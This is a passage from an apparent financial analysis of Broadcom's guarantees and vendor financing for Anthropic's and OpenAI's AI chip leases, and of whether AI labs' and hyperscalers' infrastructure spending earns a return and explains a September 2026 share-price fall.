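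The $35 billion is much more than Broadcom's own sales. In its quarterly filing, Broadcom described the purchases as "AI racks", which also contain ordinary memory, power supplies, cabling and other companies' parts. Broadcom's deal with Anthropic changed from complete racks to chips alone before the June results, according to Particle.news' *Broadcom’s AI Outlook Brightens on Anthropic Deal Shift*.

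Broadcom hasn't said how much of the $35 billion it will receive. At the $11.5 billion per gigawatt implied by its revenue forecasts, its chips would account for about a third of the money. At the $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt that Tan gave later on the call, they would account for 57% to 86%. The filing mentions no buildings or power plants, so Anthropic and Fluidstack probably have to finance those separately.

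The vehicle issued three kinds of notes. Quartz (2026) reported the interest rates, and *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026) gives the total for the senior notes.

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | about $30 billion together with A2 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
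| A2 (senior) | – | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B notes pay 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 notes because their holders are repaid after the senior lenders and can rely only on Anthropic's rent and the racks. If the senior notes had also paid 8.5%, the vehicle would have owed about $0.8 billion more interest in the first full year. Broadcom's promise probably saved less than this, because some of the difference in rates reflects seniority. Perhaps more importantly, without the promise investors might not have lent $30 billion on Anthropic's credit at any reasonable rate.

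### Residual value guarantees

A residual value guarantee is a promise to cover part of the loss if equipment is worth less than an agreed amount on a set date. Suppose a leasing company buys $10 billion of racks and rents them out for five years, and the chip supplier guarantees that the racks will be worth at least $3 billion at the end. If they turn out to be worth $1.8 billion, the supplier pays the leasing company $1.2 billion. It pays nothing if they are worth $3 billion or more.

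In that example, the supplier bears the risk that chips become obsolete faster than expected, even if the tenant pays the rent in full. By contrast, Quartz reported that in the first tranche, Broadcom owes the whole shortfall if Anthropic stops paying rent and selling the chips doesn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 notes. The contract is called a residual value support agreement, but it is close to an ordinary loan guarantee.

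The amount at risk is therefore largest in the early years, when most of the debt is still outstanding. The next table uses another invented example. The vehicle finances the same $10 billion of racks with $8.5 billion of guaranteed senior notes, which it repays in five equal yearly instalments, and $1.5 billion of junior notes.

| Tenant stops paying after | Senior notes outstanding | Normal resale value of the racks | Supplier pays | Supplier pays if the racks fetch half as much |
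|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $6.8 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 2 years | $5.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 4 years | $1.7 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.95 billion |

In all six cases, the junior lenders lose everything they are still owed. The supplier's loss depends heavily on the resale price, which is hard to predict. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that lenders lack a good reference even for the future value of GPUs, which many companies buy.

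Custom chips have fewer potential buyers. Google and Anthropic both use the Ironwood TPU, so Google could plausibly take over Anthropic's racks. Tan said OpenAI's Jalapeño chip could run other labs' models too, but no other lab has bought it yet. Lenders therefore have more reason to ask for a guarantee on OpenAI's equipment.

### How much Broadcom has guaranteed

Broadcom disclosed the first guarantee, which it made after the quarter ended, in its filing for the quarter to 3 May. It backs the customer's lease payments over five-year terms. The guaranteed amount rises as racks are installed and falls as the customer pays rent, with a maximum of $29 billion. That is slightly less than the roughly $30 billion of senior notes, probably because Anthropic will start paying rent on the first racks before the last ones arrive.

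If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can reduce its loss by taking over the lease or having the racks sold. The $29 billion is a contingent liability, an obligation that arises only if a particular event occurs, and it isn't part of the $66.7 billion of borrowing that Broadcom had on 3 May.

Thuener described the guarantees as "modest" and low-risk. The first guarantee is modest compared with Broadcom's market value of $1.7 trillion, but at its peak it would exceed the $24 billion in cash Broadcom held in August. It equals about two quarters of free cash flow at the third quarter's rate.

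The bigger uncertainty is how many more guarantees Broadcom will give. Jack Adair of Melius Research asked on the call whether to expect around $29 billion of guarantees for each gigawatt planned for Anthropic and OpenAI. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would mean $580 billion of guarantees, less whatever the labs had repaid by then. Thuener said Broadcom had nothing to announce and would judge each deal separately, so she couldn't give a maximum. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked whether the platform would finance most of the labs' 2028 capacity. Tan replied that Anthropic's planned stock market listing would change its credit standing, and Thuener said the labs would also look for money elsewhere.

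Investors learned the terms of a second large deal on 26 October, almost eight weeks after the September report. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion for a new vehicle to buy Broadcom's XPUs and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. The deal has much the same structure as an XPV tranche, though they didn't describe it as one. 金融界's *博通与美银黑石等达成630亿美元交易，为Anthropic采购芯片提供融资* (2026) gives the amount of senior debt.

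| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total financing | $35 billion | $63 billion |
| Main financiers | Apollo and Blackstone | Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone |
| Backed by Broadcom | up to $29 billion | about $43.5 billion |
| Junior financing without Broadcom's backing | $4.5 billion (13%) | about $19.5 billion (31%) |
| Deliveries | from mid-2026 | from 2027 |

If both guarantees reached their maximum at the same time, Broadcom would be backing about $72 billion of payments, or more than five quarters of its free cash flow. The actual peak should be lower because Anthropic will have paid part of the first lease before all the equipment in the second deal arrives.

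Nvidia offers similar support on a smaller scale. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee residual values for up to 25% of a project. Broadcom's maximum exposure was 83% of the first tranche and 69% of the October deal.

### Whether the financing makes demand look stronger

In vendor financing, a supplier lends to its customers or guarantees their loans so they can buy its products. Campbell and Pau, reporters at *The Information*, called the June deal a risky move by Broadcom to boost demand for its chips. They considered it riskier than Nvidia's similar deals because Broadcom has less money.

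One objection to supplier guarantees is that investors can learn less about demand from the sales they support than from ordinary sales. Suppose a lab can borrow enough to buy $10 billion of chips on its own credit, and $15 billion if the supplier guarantees the loan. With the guarantee, the supplier reports $15 billion of revenue, but investors who see only that total can't tell that $5 billion of it depends on the guarantee. If lenders come to doubt the supplier's guarantees, that $5 billion could disappear even if the lab wants as many chips as before.

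Tan and Thuener argued in September that the demand came before the financing. Thuener said the platform helped carry out purchases "where demand is already locked in", and that outside financiers assessed and funded each deal independently. Tan compared the labs to two geniuses in "outer Mongolia" who need help to go to college. He said a lab could earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt, and that investing in its customers made economic sense for Broadcom.

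Apollo, Blackstone and the other investors fund the first tranche, and Broadcom pays only after a default. The tranche therefore isn't circular in the strict sense, because Broadcom's cash doesn't go to Anthropic and back. Some independent evidence also supports Tan's view. Buyers of the B notes lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom, and in October the junior financing was more than four times as large. Those lenders would lose money if Anthropic had ordered chips that it couldn't use profitably.

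The senior lenders' participation is weaker evidence because they can rely on Broadcom's credit rating and have much less reason to examine Anthropic's business. Thuener's point that the financiers assess each deal independently therefore applies mainly to the junior notes, which are a small part of the first tranche.

Tan's figure of $30 billion a year is well above the roughly $8.3 billion of yearly equipment rent calculated earlier. But this is his estimate of what a gigawatt could earn, and Anthropic also has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff. Some of its chips train future models and earn nothing while they do.

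Anthropic may want every gigawatt it has ordered, but its ability to pay depends partly on Broadcom's guarantee. The critics are therefore right that this revenue is less secure than revenue from sales to Google or Meta. The revenue is still real, because Broadcom delivers the chips and keeps the money if Anthropic pays its rent.

A later disclosure strengthened the objection. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, described a Reuters report on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Broadcom had agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that could convert into Anthropic shares. That is about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic had committed to a five-year TPU lease. If Broadcom lent its own money for the lease, the financing would be circular, because Anthropic would be using that money to pay for equipment containing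 Broadcom's chips.

Broadcom can name another lender to take its place. Anthropic didn't expect to sell any of the notes before its listing. Since April, Anthropic has also held cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, which gives Broadcom some protection. Anthropic warned that having the same company as supplier and lender created "potential conflicts of interest". Reuters published these details on 1 October, so they can't explain how the shares moved on 3 September.

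### Why the losses would arrive together

Broadcom would have to honour its guarantees under the same conditions that would reduce its sales. Anthropic is most likely to miss rent payments if its customers spend less on AI than it expected, or if new investors refuse to fund it. In either case, it would also stop ordering chips. OpenAI sells similar products to similar customers, so it might cut its orders at the same time.

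The collateral would also lose value if several labs had too much computing capacity, because few companies would want used racks and those that did could pay less. Broadcom would then owe a larger share of the debt. The resold racks would also compete with Broadcom's new chips, so a customer that bought Anthropic's old Ironwood racks might postpone an order for newer TPUs.

By a rough calculation, if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could lose about twice as much gross profit from cancelled orders as it would pay on the first guarantee. If the default came when the guarantee was at its $29 billion maximum, and the racks sold for 40% of that amount, Broadcom would pay $17.4 billion. If Anthropic also cancelled the five gigawatts planned for 2027, Broadcom would lose about $57.5 billion of revenue, at $11.5 billion per gigawatt. At the estimated XPU gross margin of 60%, it would lose another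 $34.5 billion of gross profit.

On 3 May, Broadcom also had $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments to its own suppliers, mainly for inventory, with $55.2 billion due in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. It has to accept and pay for these goods even if a lab cancels its order. It could use some of the wafers and memory for other customers, but that would be difficult if those customers were cutting orders too.

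The risk grows with each new deal. Broadcom can easily afford a guarantee for one gigawatt, but that might not be true for 20. Tom Curcuruto, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated in August that the financing vehicle could have $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029 if it reached 20 gigawatts. In the extreme case that Broadcom guaranteed all of it, both labs defaulted and the racks again covered 40% of the debt, Broadcom would owe $222 billion. That is about four years of free cash flow at the third quarter's rate, and free cash flow would be falling.

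### What investors knew by September

Concern about the guarantees began well before the September report. Miller reported in June that the credit-rating agency S&P Global had called the first tranche "credit negative", meaning it weakened Broadcom's ability to repay its own debts. Broadcom kept its A− rating, which is several steps above the ratings considered speculative.

Curcuruto's estimate received more attention from shareholders. Broadcom's shares fell more than 5% during trading on 14 August, the day Reuters reported the estimate, according to Webull's *Broadcom Plunges 5% as Its AI Boom Faces a $370 Billion Financing*. The estimate included about $150 billion of new debt in 2027, more than four times the June deal, which Apollo had called the largest private financing ever. Other news could have contributed to the fall, but the timing suggests that shareholders were already worried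 about financing.

A week later, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that Broadcom was in talks to raise more than $60 billion. SiliconANGLE reported that the total could be higher, with $60 billion to $70 billion of senior notes and about $30 billion of junior notes, and that Broadcom might guarantee part of the debt. By the time Broadcom reported its results, investors therefore had good reason to expect another large guarantee.

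Of the eleven analysts who asked questions on the September call, three (Adair, Buchalter and Arya) asked about the labs' funding. None of the answers gave the size of a new guarantee or set a limit on the total.

However, the higher forecast on the call meant that more equipment would need financing. If the two labs account for three-quarters of the $230 billion forecast for fiscal 2028, as they do of the planned gigawatts, they will need to finance about $172 billion of chips. An investor worried about the guarantees could therefore have seen the higher forecast as both good news and a bigger risk.

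The first guarantee is too small to explain the whole fall in Broadcom's shares. Even if Anthropic defaulted at the worst moment and the racks were worthless, Broadcom would lose $29 billion, but its market value fell by $47 billion between the closes on 2 and 3 September. Future guarantees could account for the difference. If investors expected Broadcom to guarantee $370 billion of debt, they could justify the whole fall only by raising their estimate of its losses by about 13% of that amount. That would be a large change after a call on which Broadcom announced no new guarantees, so customer financing probably explains at most part of the fall.

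## Whether spending on AI infrastructure earns a return

Broadcom's guarantees cost it money only if a lab can't pay its rent, and in the long run, whether labs can pay depends on how much people and companies spend on AI. Labs and hyperscalers take what users pay for services such as Claude and ChatGPT, add borrowed money and profits from other businesses, and spend it on computing capacity. Part of that spending goes to Broadcom, Nvidia and other suppliers for equipment. In 2026 spending on equipment was growing very fast, and investors disagreed about whether users' payments would ever cover it.

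### Why suppliers can lose value while orders rise

Chips last for several years, so a supplier's sales depend on how much capacity its customers add each year, not on how much they already use. Suppose AI users need 20 gigawatts of computing this year and 40 next year. If no chips wear out, suppliers sell 20 gigawatts of them next year. Suppose also that everyone expects users to need 60 gigawatts the year after, which would mean another 20 gigawatts of sales. If users need only 45, sales fall by three-quarters to 5 gigawatts, even though the use of AI has grown by 12.5%.

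Customers order chips long before they need them, so an investor who expects a slowdown will sell suppliers' shares while shipments are still at record levels. Rising orders don't refute doubts about the return on this spending, because they show only how much demand buyers expected from users when they ordered.

Most of Broadcom's value depends on profits after the period its forecasts cover. If it meets its AI revenue forecasts and keeps an operating margin of 66%, it will earn about $18 a share in fiscal 2027 and at least $30 in fiscal 2028. Together, those earnings equal about 13% of the 2 September share price of $367.24. The other 87% depended on profits after October 2028, when customers will order more chips only if the earlier ones have earned a return.

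### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled this total from the companies' results and earnings calls. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Google $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, which leaves at least $45 billion for Microsoft. Not all of this spending goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for only $51.1 billion of Amazon's total.

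The next table shows how their forecasts for the whole of 2026 changed during the year.

| Company | Forecast in October | Change since July | Forecast in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | none | $200 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | none | $175–185 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $5 billion lower | at least $140 billion (estimate) |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | lower end raised by $5 billion | $115–135 billion |
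| Total | $720–740 billion | upper end cut by $5 billion | more than $640 billion |

FactSet's July estimate was higher, at nearly $800 billion, because it included finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). In October, the companies gave no totals for 2027 but indicated further increases. Fitzgerald thought $1 trillion was likely for that year.

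This spending has used up most of the four companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Google's was −$9.1 billion, partly because it paid a European fine and bought inventory for TPU systems that it plans to sell.

Negative cash flow doesn't prove that the investments are bad. A company that buys a server for $35,000 and earns $9,200 a year from it for five years makes a 10% return, yet it is $25,800 out of pocket after the first year. If it buys more servers each year than the year before, its cash flow can stay negative throughout the expansion, even though every server is profitable.

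Reported profits can mislead in the opposite direction, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Google told analysts that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter and generally had useful lives of six years. If that share applied to the whole $51.4 billion, Google bought about $33 billion of this equipment and will record a cost of $5.6 billion a year. If the equipment lasted only four years, the yearly cost would be $8.3 billion. Four quarters of similar purchases would then reduce annual profit by about $11 billion more than they would with a six-year life.

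Investors were nervous about returns on AI infrastructure before the October reports. EconoTimes noted that the Nasdaq composite had just had its steepest one-day fall since June. Fitzgerald wrote that Amazon's results disappointed Wall Street, although the company believed AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But Microsoft generated much more cash than analysts expected. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) called this fresh evidence that its AI spending was paying off, while some rivals had to raise more money from investors.

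Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity, not because demand had weakened. Hock Tan had warned about the same kind of delay in September.

### The revenue a gigawatt must earn

The first XPV tranche, $35 billion for about one gigawatt of equipment, makes it possible to estimate how much users would have to pay. The owner needs enough each year to recover the price and earn a return on the money still tied up. If the payments are equal, the formula is:

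yearly payment = price × r ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^n)

Here r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and n is the number of years the equipment stays in use. With a 10% cost of capital and a five-year life, the payment on $35 billion is $9.2 billion a year. The table shows the payment under other assumptions.

| Years in use | 6% cost of capital | 10% cost of capital | 15% cost of capital |
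|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $13.1 billion | $14.1 billion | $15.3 billion |
| 5 | $8.3 billion | $9.2 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 6 | $7.1 billion | $8.0 billion | $9.2 billion |

The life of the equipment matters more than the cost of capital. Shortening that life from five years to three adds $4.8 billion a year at a 10% cost of capital, while raising the cost of capital from 10% to 15% adds only $1.2 billion. Chips rarely wear out in three years, but their owner may retire them early if newer ones do the same work with much less electricity. Old chips are still worth running, though, when computing capacity is scarce.

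A gigawatt of capacity also needs a building and power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data centre's cost, so $35 billion of equipment implies about $8.8 billion for the rest. Spreading that over 20 years at 10% adds $1.0 billion a year. Running one gigawatt continuously, at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs another $0.7 billion. Including the equipment, the total is about $11 billion a year.

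A lab also has to pay its researchers and sales staff. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion of it, or 48%, on computing. Its adjusted operating margin was 19%, so its other costs, excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, were about 33% of revenue. A lab with the same cost structure can spend at most 67 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing without making a loss. It needs revenue of about $16 billion a year from each gigawatt to cover $11 billion of computing costs.

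On the September call, Tan estimated almost twice that, $30 billion. If Tan is right, the equipment would pay for itself in about two years, and even a three-year life would be long enough to earn a good return.

Anthropic's results give some support for a figure between the two. Its second-quarter revenue was 2.1 times its computing costs. If a gigawatt costs $11 billion a year, the same ratio gives about $23 billion in revenue per gigawatt. The true figure may be higher, because Anthropic rents much of its capacity from cloud companies. Their prices include a profit, so Anthropic gets less computing for its money.

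By the same formula, the four hyperscalers would need about $140 billion a year, after paying for power and staff, to earn 10% on the roughly $730 billion they expect to spend in 2026. This assumes that all four divide their spending as Google does and that their buildings last 20 years. Some of the $140 billion can come from warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but equipment bought in 2027 will require a further return.

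### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic published detailed accounts in its stock market listing prospectus in October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. The table takes Anthropic's figures from the amended prospectus, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), and its operating loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

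| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.6 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $1.03 | about $2.35 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge, recorded because some of its debt can convert into shares that had risen in value. The charge involved no cash and is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's chips earn a return.

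Growth slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising about 144% in the previous quarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last just under three years at that rate.

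OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues aren't directly comparable because the companies count sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. A lab that counts the full sale reports $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while one that counts only its share reports $80 of revenue, but the profit is the same. Anthropic counts the full sale, and nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) found that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI came from adjusting its partner sales to count them in full too. Counted that way, the two companies had about the same annualized revenue in September, since Anthropic's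 third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion a year.

At the $16 billion needed per gigawatt, the 15 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips that Anthropic plans to add in 2027 and 2028 would require about $245 billion of extra revenue a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue would have to rise from $68 billion to about $313 billion by the end of 2028, or by about 18% a quarter, which is well under half of its growth rate in the third quarter.

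OpenAI plans to add at least 6.3 gigawatts, which would require about $103 billion more in revenue. Starting from $50 billion, its revenue would need to grow by about 14% a quarter. That is less than Anthropic needs, but OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing in October and November.

These targets are too low for two reasons. Both labs also need to earn a return on the capacity they buy from other suppliers. And OpenAI spends more than twice its revenue, so it needs either much lower costs or more revenue from the capacity it already has.

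### The optimistic reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers Anthropic profitable. He wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion. It had therefore spent only about $10 billion of investors' money to build a business with tens of billions of dollars in yearly revenue. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026.

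The best evidence for the optimists is the rise in Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing. Tully reported that the company took in 67 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, and more than $2 two quarters later. This ratio should not have tripled while the business was growing so fast if AI services inevitably cost more to run than users would pay. The number of business customers paying more than $100,000 annually also rose from 950 to 11,900 in about a year.

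Optimists can explain Anthropic's third-quarter loss without assuming that demand weakened. The company had too little long-term capacity, so it bought some on short contracts, which it said cost "significantly more". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put the cost at $5 billion. If that capacity had cost 12% less, Anthropic would have made a small profit. The results also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

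On this view, Broadcom's chips help AI infrastructure earn a return. Anthropic expects to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, including data centres that it equips itself. If custom chips do the same work as GPUs for less than half the price, as Tan says, each gigawatt of capacity will have to generate less revenue to earn a return.

The hyperscalers' managers make a similar case. Amazon told analysts that cloud customers who spend more on AI also buy more storage, networking and ordinary computing, so AI revenue alone understates the return. It called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said, "We can fund this plan." Meta admitted that its AI service Muse needs a lot of computing, but expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and eventually "highly profitable". *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending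 soars* (Miller, 2026) also reported strong cloud growth at Alphabet and Microsoft.

### The sceptical reading

Sceptics accept that AI revenue is growing fast but doubt that it will keep up with the spending companies have already committed to. Tully calculated that Anthropic's seven largest infrastructure contracts total $630 billion, and that it can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that even if sales fall short. A few days later, the amended prospectus put all of Anthropic's spending commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

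These contracts make Broadcom's orders look safer than they are. If users spent less than Anthropic expected, Anthropic would at first keep paying for the chips it had promised to buy. Broadcom's sales would fall only later, when Anthropic had no reason to sign new contracts.

Falling prices could also reduce the return. Anthropic reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue compared with the second quarter. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion instead of $6.0 billion, so lower prices cancelled a tenth of the gain from higher use. Anthropic could afford that, but competition could force larger cuts. If prices fell by 30% and each gigawatt handled the same amount of work, revenue per gigawatt would fall from $23 billion to $16 billion, and the profit would disappear.

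OpenAI's results are the sceptics' strongest evidence. The company has one of the best-known AI products in the world, yet its costs far exceed its revenue and its customers stopped increasing their spending in the autumn. Landymore reported that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in a single quarter, more than all the operating losses in Anthropic's history. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion in 2025 alone, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

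OpenAI's problems may be specific to the company. Forlini attributed the slowdown partly to a poor reception for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and described strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If customers are only switching from one lab to another, the industry can still earn enough to pay for its chips. Broadcom would then lose some orders from OpenAI but could gain others from Anthropic or Google.

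The hyperscalers' growth is weaker evidence that AI spending earns a return than it appears. Anthropic's largest contracts are with companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. When Anthropic rents servers from them, their cloud revenue rises whether the money came from Anthropic's users or its investors. Strong cloud sales therefore show that labs are buying capacity, but not that users are paying enough for it. The labs' own revenue is a better measure of what users pay.

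Anthropic's accounts show that a large AI lab can roughly cover its costs while it grows, but OpenAI's do not. Optimists are extrapolating from about two good quarters at Anthropic, and sceptics from two flat months at OpenAI. Neither company has operated at close to the size it plans for 2028.

### Whether these doubts explain the fall in September

Investors didn't have most of this evidence when Broadcom's shares fell on 3 September. The table separates the news that came before the earnings report from the news that followed it.

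| Date | News | Implication for returns on AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion in May | Favourable |
| July | The four hyperscalers forecast at least $720 billion of spending | Higher revenue needed |
| 15 August | Anthropic told investors that second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion, with positive adjusted operating income | Favourable |
| 2 September | Broadcom raised its AI forecasts | Higher revenue needed |
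| Late October | Free cash flow turned negative at three hyperscalers | Mixed |
| 2 November | Anthropic reported slower growth and an operating loss | Unfavourable |
| 4 December | News reports put OpenAI's revenue at the same level as two months earlier | Unfavourable |

The question of returns was not new. In early August, Shaw (2026) asked in *As AI spend continues to soar* when investors would start to be rewarded. But the latest news about the labs was good. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's May figure in June, and Fortune (2026) published the preliminary second-quarter results in August. Anyone who sold Broadcom shares on 3 September because they thought AI users were paying too little was acting on an older worry, or on a guess that later proved partly right.

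None of three news reports from the time tied the fall in Broadcom's shares to doubts about the return on AI spending. TMTPost's *博通跌近6%逾4个月新低，Q4营收指引逊预期* attributed the fall to the total revenue forecast. It recorded a low of $345.58 that morning, the lowest price since 8 April. Kwon pointed to the high expectations that Nvidia had created and took Broadcom's results as confirmation that large technology companies were still investing in AI. trend.at's *Broadcom wächst dank hoher KI-Nachfrage weiter rasant* (2026) mentioned the revenue forecast and the falling share price together.

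Two weeks later, Sirois (2026), in *Investors Want to Know When Broadcom's Custom Hyperscaler Chips Will Move*, described investors debating whether "the hardest part of the trade is still ahead" while Broadcom's orders tripled and its shares kept sliding. This is the closest link between investors' reaction and the question of AI returns. But the article is about the September drift rather than the fall on the day after the report, and the debate could cover competition and margins as well as AI returns.

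Even the reports that attributed the stock's fall to the revenue forecast relied mainly on timing. Timing is reasonable evidence for the first drop, which came within minutes of the press release. Judging by TMTPost's figures, weak demand for AI chips doesn't seem to have been the reason, since Broadcom's AI forecast of $21.7 billion was 1.7% above the consensus of $21.33 billion.

If investors had become more doubtful about AI spending in general on 3 September, they would probably have sold shares in other AI companies too, but Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta all closed higher.

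On 4 December, when reports came out that OpenAI's revenue was flat, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, fell 12%. Forlini linked both falls to the OpenAI news, although the Nvidia chief executive's appearance before a Senate committee the day before was also hurting Nvidia's shares. Losses tend to spread across the industry when investors worry about whether AI users will pay enough, but in September they had not spread by the close of trading.

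A narrower doubt, about Anthropic and OpenAI alone, fits the price movements better, because Nvidia sells to many more buyers and depends less on the two labs. The September call also raised how much the labs would have to earn. For example, the two gigawatts added to Anthropic's plan for 2027 would need about $33 billion of revenue a year. An investor whose forecast of Anthropic's revenue hadn't changed could therefore have seen the larger order as riskier. But no analyst on the call asked whether AI users would spend enough to pay for the labs' chips, though some asked how the labs would fund them.
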